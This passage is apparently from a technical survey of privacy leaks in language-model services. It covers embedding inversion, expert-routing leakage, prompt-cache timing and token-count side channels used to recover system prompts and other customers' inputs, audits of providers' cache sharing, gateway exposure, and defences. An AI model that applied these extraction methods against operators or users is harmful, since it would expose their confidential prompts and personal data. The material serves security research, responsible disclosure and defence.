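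The lower figures from 2026 do not show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. Under these settings, the inverter recovered 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, less than from either commercial model. The high score on health requests may partly reflect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and there was no control without the embedding to measure how much the inverter could guess from patterns learned in training. Training an inverter for each commercial model took about 60 hours on five GPUs, after which an attacker can apply it to any number of stolen embeddings.

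Recovery depends heavily on passage length. At about 81 tokens, the 2023 method still recovered most of the words (token F1 of 84) but seldom the whole passage. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, with 94% exact recovery on GTR-base. They also found that an inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages, so it helps an attacker to know roughly how long the stored texts are.

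An attacker who wants a customer's details doesn't need to recover a passage exactly. On 32-token clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names in them. The names were invented because the hospital records were anonymous. Seputis and colleagues tried to recover passwords from an old leak, each embedded on its own. With ada-002 embeddings, the inverter recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, though it had never been trained on passwords. With GTR-base embeddings, it recovered none.

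Later methods need less preparation. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare six attacks published from 2023 to 2026. Two of these, from 2025 and 2026, train no inverter and only need to query the embedding model. A 2024 attack needs no access to the model but relies on a small leaked set of texts with their embeddings. It also recovers less, scoring 0.22 out of 1 on a measure of words shared in the same order when tested on one collection with OpenAI embeddings. All six require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends inversion to databases built from images of document pages.

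Keeping the embedding model secret may not stop these attacks. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider can often identify the model from the documents a search returns, without seeing any embeddings. Their test assumes that the document collection is public, which a shop's private manuals would not be, and that the right model is on the outsider's list of candidates.

Embedding inversion mainly threatens the documents and customer records that software copies into prompts, because operators have little reason to put the system prompt itself in a search database. Inversion works well on text the length of a delivery address, but it would probably not recover most of the wording of a nine-hundred-word document stored as one embedding.

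### Expert routing

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which saves computation by dividing parts of each layer into smaller sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. These choices depend on the token and its context, so a record of them carries information about the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much expert selections reveal about the text. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers, each of which sends a token to four of 32 experts. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice holds at most 15.1 bits and all 24 layers hold at most 363. Some choices are much more common than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits, and information shared between layers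 lowers it further. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes less than 18 bits.

A simple network that used the expert-routing choices for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens. A second network, trained on 100 million tokens, used the choices for a whole 32-token passage together and identified 91.2%. At that rate, an average passage would contain about three wrong tokens, which would rarely obscure its meaning but could easily make a recovered password unusable.

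The observer in this experiment had an error-free record of the routing choices at every layer and a copy of the same model to train on. A company that hosts part of a distributed model could have such a record. When experts run on separate machines, someone who sees only which machines are busy might be able to infer the routing. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier work that inferred routing from a graphics processor's performance counters, but they took no such measurements themselves. When they replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones to imitate a poor measurement, text recovery became less accurate but remained possible. They have not established how well the method works on passages of hundreds of tokens.

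Routing can also let one customer's request affect another's reply. Servers process requests in batches, and in expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch and skips the rest. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) exploited this in a Google DeepMind study, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*. When a guessed token and the victim's token tie for an expert's last place, the order of the requests determines which one the expert processes, and the attacker can detect the difference in the model's output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words.

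It did so under very unusual conditions. The researchers attacked the first two layers of Mixtral 8x7B, which they had changed to use expert-choice routing. Each secret was a single common English word spelled out in letters, so the attacker had only 27 symbols to choose from. The researchers rounded the router's numbers to produce ties. The attacker also had a copy of the model, could repeatedly place the victim's message in the same batch, and controlled the order of requests. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems, but the experiment shows that batching can break the separation between tenants even if they share no stored data. A provider can prevent this by making each user's routing independent of everyone else's, and adding randomness to the routing or the batch order would disrupt the attack.

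### Protecting stored and transmitted numbers

The simplest protection is to withhold embeddings and expert-routing records from people who don't need them. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and deletion rules suited to the text they came from. A search service can compare embeddings internally and return only the matching documents. This doesn't reduce search quality, but it prevents developers from running separate analyses on the embeddings. Nuriyev and Kulp give similar advice for expert-routing records, which most services could avoid logging or exporting. These measures don't protect embeddings from the host itself, which needs them to run searches.

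Encrypting a database protects it from a thief who takes the files without the key. In an ordinary system, the server still has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, so an insider on that server can read them. Neither Elaasar and Lopes nor Seputis and colleagues measured the overhead of encryption. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number takes little computation, but it doesn't protect the embeddings. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo the multiplication by rescaling each embedding to a standard length.

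Adding noise protects embeddings better than it protects response times. An observer can average out the noise in response times by taking many measurements, which isn't possible when a database stores only one noisy copy of each embedding. In the 2023 experiments, a small amount of noise cut the inverter's BLEU to 13% of its original value and lowered search quality by only about 2%. More noise seriously damaged search. But the inverter was trained on clean embeddings, and Morris and colleagues present noise only as a possible defence against naive attacks.

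Rounding embeddings to eight bits needs no such tuning. Seputis and colleagues found that it lowered the inverter's BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments and left search quality unchanged. On short questions, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. These figures probably overstate the protection too, because the inverter was again trained on unrounded embeddings. GTR-base's 768 numbers still hold 6,144 bits after rounding, many times what a 32-token text requires, so an attacker who trained an inverter on rounded embeddings might recover much of the lost accuracy.

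Feng and colleagues instead change what the database stores. A language model writes several questions that each document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of these questions rather than the document's own. An attacker who inverts the embeddings can recover at best the questions. On average the recovered text scored 0.27 out of 1 for words shared with the original document, and 0.34 when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Search quality stayed close to that of an unprotected system, but the owner has to generate the questions in advance and store several embeddings per document. A question such as "What is the highest discount on sofas?" also still reveals that the shop has a policy on sofa discounts, though not the figure.

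Hidden states are harder to protect because the next machine in a split model needs them to continue the calculation. Dong and colleagues tested rounding, randomly deleting values, and two ways of adding noise. When the observer lacked the model's weights, none of these defenses stopped their attack without also making the model's output much worse.

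## Laboratory experiments on shared prompt caches

Tenants cannot read the keys and values in a shared prefix cache, but a fast start to a reply can reveal that somebody recently sent a text with the same opening. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces this leak to the cache's lookup key, which servers compute from the tokens alone. Two tenants who send the same opening therefore get the same lookup key and reuse the same cached keys and values.

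To test its suspicion that the furniture shop is using its template, the consultancy only has to send the template to the service the shop uses and time the reply. Song and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model on an A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, needs about 0.45 ms to process one prompt token and almost no time to load a stored result. Reusing the stored result for a 1,200-token template would therefore save about half a second.

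### Testing a text in parts

A rival who has never seen the template has to guess it, and the cache makes this easier because a match can be partial. The server can reuse the first ten tokens of a stored text even if the rest differs, so the rival can confirm the beginning and then guess the next token.

The random sixteen-character code in the earlier example has 62^16 possible values. If the model reads each character as a separate token, an observer who already has all the text before the code and can confirm one character at a time needs at most 16 × 62 = 992 guesses. Random codes are among the hardest secrets to reconstruct from replies or logprobs, but their randomness gives them little protection when a cache matches single tokens.

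The reduction in guesses depends on how many tokens the server matches at a time. SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models, can match one token at a time. vLLM, another such program, stores tokens in blocks, which held 16 tokens each in the version that *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested. With blocks that size, the timing changes only when a guess gets all 16 tokens right, so if the code filled one block, the observer would again face all 62^16 possibilities.

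Matching from the first token also limits what an observer can test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, measured this with a 300-token document on Llama 2 7B. A hit saved 17.68 ms when the text in front of the document was right, but the difference was 0.06 ms when that text was wrong, far too small to distinguish from noise. The shop's customers all send their messages behind the same system prompt, so one customer can test guesses about what another has written. To test guesses about the system prompt itself, a customer would need some way to reach the same model and cache with no system prompt in front.

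Some newer caches remove this restriction and reuse stored text wherever it appears in a prompt, which speeds up applications that copy the same documents into many requests. The software loads complete blocks and recomputes the rest. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting delay reveals the length of the hidden text before a document to within one token. They also recovered private text from such a cache, with success rates of up to 100% when the set of possible texts was small.

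### Recovering system prompts

In the first experiments, Song and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B on SGLang 0.3.0 with two A100s. The attacker was on the same local network, used a chatbot with a hidden system prompt, and could also send requests directly to the model behind it. With one timing per guess, their detector recognised 88% of single-token hits and raised a false alarm on 10% of misses. Combining ten timings raised the detection rate to 99% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

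To reconstruct prompts, Song and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the next token of a system prompt and used the detector to check its guesses. They report recovering individual tokens with 89% accuracy, using an average of 111 queries per recovered token. If every step succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would recover twenty tokens in a row only about 10% of the time. The researchers attacked 200 prompts, and the 100 most successful attacks recovered an average of 11.58 tokens each. The longest recovery was 81 tokens.

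A dozen tokens often do little more than state the assistant's role, which its users already know. The furniture shop's discount rule would probably come much later. At 111 queries per token, the shop's 1,200-token prompt would take about 134,000 queries if the attack never got stuck. In the experiment it usually got stuck, because Song and colleagues gave up on a token after 80 wrong guesses. They attribute this to the predictor rather than the detector, so a better predictor would recover more. But their predictor was trained on prompts from the same synthetic collection as the targets, so prompts written by people would probably be harder to guess, as they were for the inverters that work from replies.

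Timing attacks can also confirm a known text over the internet. Song and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial service, with all users sharing a single account, as is common. The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tried to identify which of them another user had submitted. Timing each document once gave 89% accuracy with 5% false alarms. An attacker who learned that a law firm was summarising a particular company's filings could guess that a merger was planned.

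### What one positive reading is worth

The reliability of a positive reading depends on how likely the guess was to be right, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector finds 99% of hits and raises false alarms on 0.3% of misses, and an observer uses it to test 1,000 candidates for the next piece of a prompt, exactly one of which is correct. The detector will almost always flag the correct candidate, but it will also flag about three of the others, so on average only about one of its four positive readings is genuine.

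In general, if q is the probability that a candidate is right before the test, h the share of true hits that the detector finds, and f its false-alarm rate, then

Pr(right | positive) = qh / (qh + (1 − q)f)

With q = 0.001, h = 0.99 and f = 0.003, the result is about 25%. With the single-timing detector (h = 0.88, f = 0.10), it is under 1%.

A second positive test on a flagged candidate would raise the probability that it is correct from 25% to about 99%, provided the two tests are independent. They may not be, because a temporary lull in traffic could make two wrong guesses in a row look fast.

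The consultancy is in a much better position than someone searching through candidates. If it was already 50% sure that the shop used its template, one positive reading from the same detector would make it 99.7% sure. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the number of guesses in these attacks and makes each positive reading more trustworthy.

### What the observer already knew

In *I Know What You Asked*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the prompt beforehand. They ran their attack, PromptPeek, against Llama 2 13B on SGLang with one A100. The attack used the order of the replies, so the attacker didn't need to measure fractions of a millisecond. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to waiting requests with more of their text in the cache, so a correct guess was answered before the wrong ones.

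Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker. The first knew nothing about the prompt, the second knew the template but not what the user had filled in, and the third knew the user's input and the model's reply but not the template. The third case most resembles stealing an operator's system prompt, because an attacker who uses the product can supply the input and read the reply.

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng and colleagues gave the observer more information to start with. They attacked a medical questionnaire, and the observer already had its template, its six fields and a model of which answers tend to go together. They built that model from more than 16,000 records they had extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors. The service ran Llama 2 70B on vLLM 0.6.2 with eight graphics processors. Zheng and colleagues set practical limits on time, request rate and cache memory,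 and each attack could last at most five minutes.

| Study | What the observer knew | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A large collection of similar system prompts | An average of 11.58 tokens from the best 100 of 200 prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing about the prompt | 31–90% of prompts in full |
| Wu and colleagues | The template | 94–99.7% of users' inputs in full |
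| Wu and colleagues | The user's input and the reply | 43–99.5% of templates in full |
| Zheng and colleagues | The template and similar medical records | 62% of disease fields, at most 12.5% of complete inputs |

The ranges for PromptPeek come from three collections of prompts. Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95%, 99% and 98% for the three kinds of observer, but those rates include partial recoveries. The lowest figure in each range comes from prompts sold on PromptBase, which were hard to predict because of their odd layouts, emojis and typing errors. Operators' prompts may well resemble these more than the tidy prompts in the public collections. The attack fully recovered 78 of 180 PromptBase templates.

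Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 requests for an observer without background knowledge and 24 for one with it. Recovery stops at the first token the observer cannot guess, so Wu and colleagues suggest that putting rare tokens into a prompt could help protect it. Their request counts leave out the filler requests the method needs, so the real traffic would be heavier and easier to notice.

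In the medical experiment, the time and memory limits reduced the share of complete inputs that the best method recovered from 49% to 12.5%. The share of disease fields recovered fell much less, from 67.5% to 62%, because the observer reached that field early. Zheng and colleagues point out that the attack cannot link a recovered input to a particular person.

The 100% success rate that *Governing the KV Cache* reports for all three prompt reconstruction attacks holds only under a few favourable test conditions. PromptPeek recovered all 153 prompts in a test on Llama 3 8B, but that model needs much less cache memory per token, so the victim's text stayed in the cache longer while the attacker made guesses. Similar memory savings in newer models could give attackers more time.

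The early papers also don't establish the minimum number of requests an attack needs. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the guessing model on texts from the victim's field, with extra emphasis on words it found hard to predict. On questions about company finances, the average number of requests per token fell 12.48-fold, from 241 to 19, and the share of questions recovered within 1,000 requests rose from 2% to 90%. On two collections of medical questions, requests per token fell less, by about half on one and two thirds on the other.

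Training on the wrong field made the attack less efficient than no training at all. For one of the medical collections, a model trained on finance needed 54% more requests than an untrained model. Wang and colleagues studied users' questions rather than system prompts, but an attacker seeking a system prompt usually knows what the product is for and so is unlikely to train on the wrong field.

### Caches that match by meaning

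Some applications store whole answers instead of keys and values. A semantic cache stores each answer with the embedding of its question. When the embedding of a new question is close enough to a stored one, the application returns the stored answer without running the model. If one customer asks the furniture shop whether sofas are returnable and another asks how to send a sofa back, the second customer may receive the answer generated for the first.

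An observer can detect a stored question in a semantic cache without knowing its exact wording. The timing signal is also much larger, since a stored answer arrives in milliseconds and a new one can take several seconds. But the cache compares questions, so it exposes what customers have asked rather than the operator's system prompt.

Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their attacker tried to detect whether someone had asked about a named person with a particular illness. Repeated trials improved detection, as described earlier, but false alarms remained. After five trials, the attack wrongly flagged 15.2% of requests that had the right name but a different illness, 6.2% of those with the right illness but a different name, and 0.5% of unrelated requests. A positive result was therefore stronger evidence of the general subject than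 of the diagnosis.

Zheng and colleagues attacked the same software using questions to a legal advice service. They grouped a large public collection of legal questions by meaning and searched the groups for a question similar enough to trigger a stored answer. The success rate ranged from 43% for questions about infringement to 100% for traffic accidents and property disputes. Each of the 13 areas of law had only about 30 test questions, so the differences between areas are uncertain. The attack also recovers only the meaning of a question, not its wording.

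This can still harm an operator whose customers expect confidentiality. According to *LaCache* (2026), defences for semantic caches are less developed than the attacks on them.

### Length, hardware and load

Most of these experiments used servers that the researchers controlled. For *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured what affects the timing gap between cache hits and misses, then designed a defence that takes those factors into account. They ran models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on vLLM. The gap grew with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and was negligible for the smallest model. It was narrower on an H100 graphics processor than on the slower A100, because the H100 recomputed uncached text more quickly.

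Timing can confirm a guess at a long prompt much more easily than it can recover the prompt token by token. In the earlier example, the server's ordinary delays have a standard deviation of 50 ms. Reusing the consultancy's whole template saves about 540 ms by Song and colleagues' estimate, which a single timing would clearly reveal. One additional correct token saves only 0.45 ms, so by the earlier formula for averaging, an observer would need about 49,000 independent timings to reach an advantage of 0.68 on that token. Long prompts and large models therefore increase the risk of confirmation much more than the risk of step-by-step recovery. PromptPeek avoids part of this problem by using reply order, but only on servers that schedule requests by their cache matches.

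When Pennas and colleagues sent more requests per second, the timing difference between cache hits and misses shrank because queueing and batching delays obscured the time saved by the cache. At high load, they found hits and misses nearly indistinguishable on every model and processor they tested.

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, September 2026) examined this more closely on a live server with real users. The server ran an eight-billion-parameter model on vLLM with one NVIDIA GB10 processor. Abu Bakar added artificial traffic and measured Cohen's d, the difference between the average times for cache misses and hits divided by their standard deviation.

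With no artificial traffic, d averaged 0.78. Two programs sending continuous requests reduced it to 0.21. The average fell further with four programs and again with eight, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from chance. If the noise is normally distributed, d values of 0.78 and 0.21 correspond to advantages of about 0.30 and 0.08 from a single timing. With two programs running, an observer would need about 14 times as many independent timings to do as well as with no artificial traffic.

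Another 120 runs varied how much of the time the artificial requests overlapped with the tests. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss (random guessing would give 0.5). It also shows how often a simple attacker who compares pairs of timings and takes a majority vote would be right.

| Time with artificial traffic | Hit faster than miss | Right after one comparison | Right after nine comparisons |
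|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| About 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Nearly all | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

Intermittent traffic hid the signal better than constant traffic. Abu Bakar suggests that constant traffic slows both members of a pair about equally, while intermittent traffic may slow only one. The pattern held in a second experiment that alternated between conditions to reduce the effect of changes over the day. The main drop also recurred on vLLM with two processors, where d fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because SGLang had to share its hardware with the live service, so it is unclear how far the result applies to SGLang, on which both Song and colleagues and Wu and colleagues ran their attacks.

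In Abu Bakar's figures, accuracy stayed above chance at every level of traffic, and nine comparisons always gave higher accuracy than one. These results don't support Pennas and colleagues' description of the leak as effectively eliminated at high load. Load makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the information. It also doesn't hide every time saving, since a cache hit can let the requests queued behind it finish sooner.

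Other users' traffic can also push the victim's text out of the cache before the attacker has recovered it. Wu and colleagues found that PromptPeek recovered much shorter prompts once there were more than about 200 users. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users produced less than one request per second. A busy commercial service handles far more than that, though it also spreads the work over many machines with more memory. On such a service, the attacker's request has to reach either a machine that holds the victim's text or a storage pool that several machines share. Wu and colleagues did not test this on a public cloud.

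For these reasons, laboratory success rates overstate what an attacker would achieve on a busy service, even one that lets different tenants share a cache. Heavy traffic protects system prompts less than users' messages. A customer's question may soon leave the cache, but each new customer of the furniture shop causes the shop's system prompt to be sent again, which keeps it there. Traffic therefore makes each timing less reliable but gives the attacker more time to collect timings. Abu Bakar warns against treating load as a defence, because an attacker can repeat the test or wait for a quiet hour.

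## Audits of commercial services and what providers changed

In most of the laboratory attacks, the researchers ran the server and chose which users shared its cache. Commercial providers make that choice for their customers, who in 2024 often could not find out what it was. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers from the outside in September and October 2024.

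### How the Stanford audit worked

The Stanford University team collected two sets of response times from each service. For the first set, one user sent a string of random letters and another user then sent a string with the same beginning. For the second set, a user sent a random string that nobody had sent before. The strings were 5,000 tokens long, so an accidental match with a real customer's prompt was practically impossible. Both sets of times come from the same distribution unless the service shares cached work between the two users, in which case the times in the first set tend to be shorter.

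To compare the sets, Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible cutoff time, the test takes the share of first-set replies that arrived before the cutoff and subtracts the share of second-set replies that did. The largest difference is D. With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is approximately

p ≈ exp(−250 D²)

The team counted a result as caching only if p was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a D of about 0.27. They used a slightly stricter threshold where they ran several versions of a test.

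D also equals the advantage, in the sample, that an observer gets by answering "hit" whenever a reply is faster than the best cutoff. The audit can therefore find only leaks that give a large advantage from a single timing. A service like the one in the earlier example, where one timing gave an advantage of only 0.08, would almost certainly pass, although an observer could still detect hits by averaging many timings. So a negative result doesn't rule out caching, though a positive one is very strong evidence of it.

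Each service went through up to four rounds. The first tested for caching of identical prompts from one user, and the second for caching of prompts that shared only their first 95%. The third involved two users in the same organisation (a group with common billing and membership), and the fourth involved two unrelated customers. Testing stopped if a service showed no caching in a round.

The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared only within an organisation. OpenAI shared the cache globally for an embedding model, but only within an organisation for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Anthropic and OpenAI had documented this limit for their chat models, so these two results also served as a check on the method.

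The embedding services of OpenAI and Azure showed cache sharing between users only after the first user had sent the same text 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services had many servers with separate caches, so a text had to reach enough of them before another user's request was likely to hit a cached copy. This gives little protection to a heavily used system prompt, which may be sent thousands of times a day.

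### Detecting a text without recovering one

The audit showed that one customer could find out whether another had sent a text with a known beginning. The researchers tested this with random letters they had made up, and did not recover anyone's prompt.

Gu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time but could not. In preliminary experiments, they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and repeating a measurement was difficult because each attempt added the tested text to the cache. They thought the laboratory attacks published by then were unlikely to threaten real services, partly because Song and colleagues had cleared the cache between measurements and worked without network delays. They did not rule out better attacks, and they expected prompts that follow a known template with only a few private fields to be easier targets.

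DeepSeek's results show how much a negative finding depends on the test. Gu and colleagues found no difference in response times between cache hits and misses, even though the token counts in DeepSeek's replies confirmed that hits were occurring. Song and colleagues could tell hits from misses by timing when they tested the document summariser described in the previous section. Their documents were much longer, which probably explains the difference, though the service may also have changed between the tests. The users in Song and colleagues' test all shared one account, so the result doesn't conflict with DeepSeek's statement that it keeps each user's cache separate. Gu and colleagues confirmed that separation from the token counts.

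### A model's design, and the disclosure

The timings also revealed a detail that OpenAI had not published: its embedding model text-embedding-3-small must be a decoder, assuming that it is a Transformer, as nearly all current language models are. The model replied faster to texts that shared only their opening with an earlier one. A decoder processes text from left to right, as chat models do, so its servers can use a prefix cache. In an encoder, the other main design for embedding models, every token depends on every other, so changing the ending makes all the stored work useless.

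Gu and colleagues checked that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending did, which ruled out that OpenAI was returning stored answers. The embeddings in fast replies, which took about 35 ms instead of the usual 80 to 120, differed from those in normal replies by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each coordinate. The team suspects that the cache stored its contents at lower precision. If so, a cache hit could be detected from the output.

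In October 2024 the researchers reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared.

A later test suggests that Fireworks changed too. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) adapted the Stanford method and tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. It found no sign that separate accounts using these providers directly shared a cache. According to Sun and Xiao, Fireworks now cites timing attacks as its reason for isolating caches.

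### Where providers now draw the boundary

The table sets the 2024 results beside the most recent boundary that each provider has stated or that researchers have measured.

| Provider | Widest sharing found in 2024 | Most recent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All customers (embeddings); organisation (chat) | Organisation, with optional keys to separate customers inside it |
| Anthropic | Organisation | Workspace or organisation, depending on the platform |
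| Microsoft Azure | All customers (embeddings) | Azure subscription |
| Google | No caching detected | Google Cloud project |
| Fireworks | All customers | Account |
| Groq | No caching detected | No sharing between accounts in the 2025 test |
| DeepSeek | Single user, from token counts | Single user, as stated in 2024 |

Anthropic describes its cache boundaries in the most detail. On its own interface, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, it isolates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account that a company might create for each team or product. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of the service, it promises isolation only between organisations. However, Google stated in March 2026 that caches for Claude models are unique to a project, and one organisation can have many projects. A company that relies on separate projects to keep two products apart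 would need to know which description is right.

As of May 2026, Microsoft promised not to share in-memory caches between Azure subscriptions, the units in which it bills cloud customers. It did not make the same promise for extended caches, which can last 24 hours. Customers could not turn caching off.

OpenAI does not share caches between organisations or processing regions. It now also sells a minimum lifetime of twelve hours for stored prompts, instead of the default thirty minutes. Operators that buy it save money on instructions that customers use intermittently, but anyone who shares the cache has more time to detect a stored prompt.

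These policies close the channel that the Stanford audit found, provided the companies implement them correctly. The consultancy could then no longer use its own OpenAI account to check whether the furniture shop's account had sent the template.

### Cache hits in usage data and bills

The provider's interface returns a usage record with each reply that includes the number of cached tokens, so anyone who can read it can detect a cache hit without timing responses. In one test Fahey ran at Groq, the response times did not meet the threshold for detecting sharing, but the token counts showed a hit every time. Heavy traffic and network delays, which obscure timing, therefore do not hide cache hits from an observer who can see the counts.

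Removing the counts would not hide cache hits if they still changed the bill. Under Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, writing a 3,000-token system prompt to the cache costs 1.5 cents and reading it back costs 0.06 cents, a 25-fold difference. Anthropic also doesn't deduct cache hits from a customer's rate limit, so the remaining allowance could reveal a hit. OpenAI does count cached tokens towards its limits.

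OpenAI caches its own hidden instructions along with the rest of the prompt, but doesn't include them in the reported count of cached tokens or count them towards the minimum length for caching. If a match covers 400 tokens of OpenAI's instructions and 1,500 tokens of the furniture shop's prompt, OpenAI reports 1,500 cached tokens on GPT-5.6 and later models. On earlier models, it also rounds the figure down to a multiple of 128. The exclusion applies only to OpenAI's own text, so the figures still include the shop's prompt.

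Rounding token counts makes it harder to rebuild a text step by step. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated the recovery of 192 words from secret phrases, giving the observer the correct earlier words each time. The observer could identify all 192 words from exact counts, but only 16 or 17 when counts were rounded down to multiples of eight. Rounding hardly affects the consultancy, however, because a match on a 1,200-token template is obvious even when counts are rounded to multiples of 128.

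The usage record goes to the furniture shop's software, so the shop's customers would have to rely on timing unless the shop displayed the figures in its product.

### Many customers behind one account

Every boundary in the table separates accounts or parts of accounts, and a provider cannot tell who is using them. The furniture shop's customers all use the shop's account, so they may share a cache. This would expose their messages to each other more than it would expose the shop's instructions.

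Resellers put system prompts at greater risk. A reseller, or gateway, offers many companies' models through one interface and pays the providers itself. Its customers are often operators, who write their prompts from the first word and can read the usage record. If the gateway sends all their requests through one account, the provider treats the operators as one organisation. The consultancy could then test its template against the recent prompts of every operator in that account.

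Fahey found that customers of OpenRouter, a large gateway, shared caches at all three providers that had kept accounts apart when he used them directly. For Groq, every test between two OpenRouter customers reported cached tokens, and for Fireworks the response times gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. For OpenAI, only 4.8% of tests reported a hit, far below Fahey's 50% threshold for detecting sharing from token counts. He still counted this as a leak, which was reasonable because only a shared cache could produce a match between two customers on thousands of random letters. The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after he sent an invitation.

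Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with token counts. On one OpenRouter route, a second account could read the first one's cached text in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own credentials and in none of the five that used customers' keys. Among the 28 proprietary chat models in a week of OpenRouter's popularity rankings, they found cache sharing on 12, found none on the one route they could test for another model, got inconclusive results for 11 and did not test four. The 12 models carried about a third of the traffic to the models in the sample. The share of requests exposed is unknown, because requests for one model can take several routes and the ranking does not show which were used.

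Sun and colleagues examined five open-source gateway programs and found that none tied a customer to a particular provider account by default. Three chose a new credential for every request, which spread each customer's text across more caches over time. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's text through all five programs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though at Anthropic this affected only requests with caching turned on.

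Even within one program, whether customers were separated could depend on the path a request took. Sub2API separated them on its dedicated Grok connection but not on its general OpenAI connection. A second gateway further along the route can also undo the first one's separation by overwriting the customer's identity. An operator therefore can't judge its exposure just by knowing which gateway software it uses.

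Provider limits prevent a large gateway from giving every customer a separate account. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request and that Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces in an organisation. A gateway with 10,000 customers and 100 workspaces would average 100 customers per workspace. If it assigns them at random, a particular rival has about a 1% chance of sharing the furniture shop's cache.

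A hit also doesn't identify who sent the text. The consultancy would learn only that some customer of the gateway had recently used its template. That customer might be the furniture shop or a client that had paid for the template. A hit reveals more about each customer when fewer customers share the account.

The minimum length for caching does little to protect private text that follows a public opening. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published prompts for the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with at least 1,559 tokens that an outsider could reproduce exactly, more than the 1,024-token minimum on OpenAI's newer models. An outsider can use this opening to reach the minimum and then test guesses about the private text that follows.

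In one controlled experiment, Sun and colleagues also recovered an unknown text through a commercial gateway. They targeted a sequence of eight words in a second account of their own, using a route to a Grok model on which the token counts rose by one for each correct word. They recovered the sequence without an error in 258 requests, including a complete control run in which the second account sent nothing. Each word was one of four known options, so the sequence held 16 bits, less than three characters of a random code. They found no stable conditions for recovering arbitrary text from a live service. The experiment shows that step-by-step recovery can work outside the laboratory, but operators currently have more reason to worry about attackers confirming text the attackers already have.

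### Separating customers below the account

An operator that uses a gateway can avoid sharing an account by supplying its own provider key, though it then loses the single bill. A gateway or application that puts all its customers in one account needs another way to tell the provider which customer sent each request.

OpenAI's cache key is the closest thing to this among the commercial services, but descriptions of its strength differ. Fahey called it a routing hint, which sends customers to different servers but doesn't guarantee that they never share one. When Sun and colleagues had a gateway derive the key from each customer's identity and override any key the customer supplied, detection across customers fell from three of three trials to none of three. In August 2026 they still considered this a measured effect, not a security guarantee. OpenAI now states that the key "separates cache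 reuse between groups of requests", and recommends one per customer to help prevent probing. In most of its guidance, however, OpenAI promises separate token counts and charges. The three trials also relied on token counts, so there is less evidence that the key separates response times.

Separation costs money when customers would otherwise share a long opening. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests, each preceded by a public coding-assistant prompt, and estimated that complete separation would cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing everything. Sharing only the public opening and separating the rest added an estimated 1.7 to 2.5% to the cost. This cheaper arrangement doesn't suit a secret system prompt, because the gateway would have to treat it as private from the first word.

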